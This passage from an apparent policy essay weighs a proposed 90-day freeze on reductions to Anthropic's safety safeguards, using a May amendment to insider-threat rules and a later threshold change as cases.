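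A freeze is meant to prevent changes like the May amendment. With one in place, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the March insider rule, find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or postpone the release.

The freeze might not have made anyone much safer. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised the amendment, thought the narrower rule was defensible at the weapons threshold, the only one at issue for that model. The freeze would also have kept the contradiction about state-compromised employees in the text for longer. A company should be able to correct such an error at any time, but somebody then has to decide whether a correction actually reduces the safeguards required.

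Another practical difficulty is that a company rarely knows 90 days ahead when it will activate a standard. It could avoid this problem by publishing reductions at any time but applying them only after 90 days. The May footnote would then have taken effect on 12 August. If Anthropic could not meet the March rule, it would have had to hold back Claude Opus 4 for 82 days. That delay would hurt a company in a close race, but far less than the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared at higher thresholds.

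The delay would have to cover capability thresholds and definitions as well as safeguards. Otherwise a company could leave the safeguards alone and make the threshold harder to reach, as Anthropic did in July 2026. The delay would also need an exception for mistakes that need urgent correction, such as requiring a monitoring tool that turns out to have a security flaw. Anthropic could let the Trust approve those exceptions, so that the company would not be the only judge of urgency.
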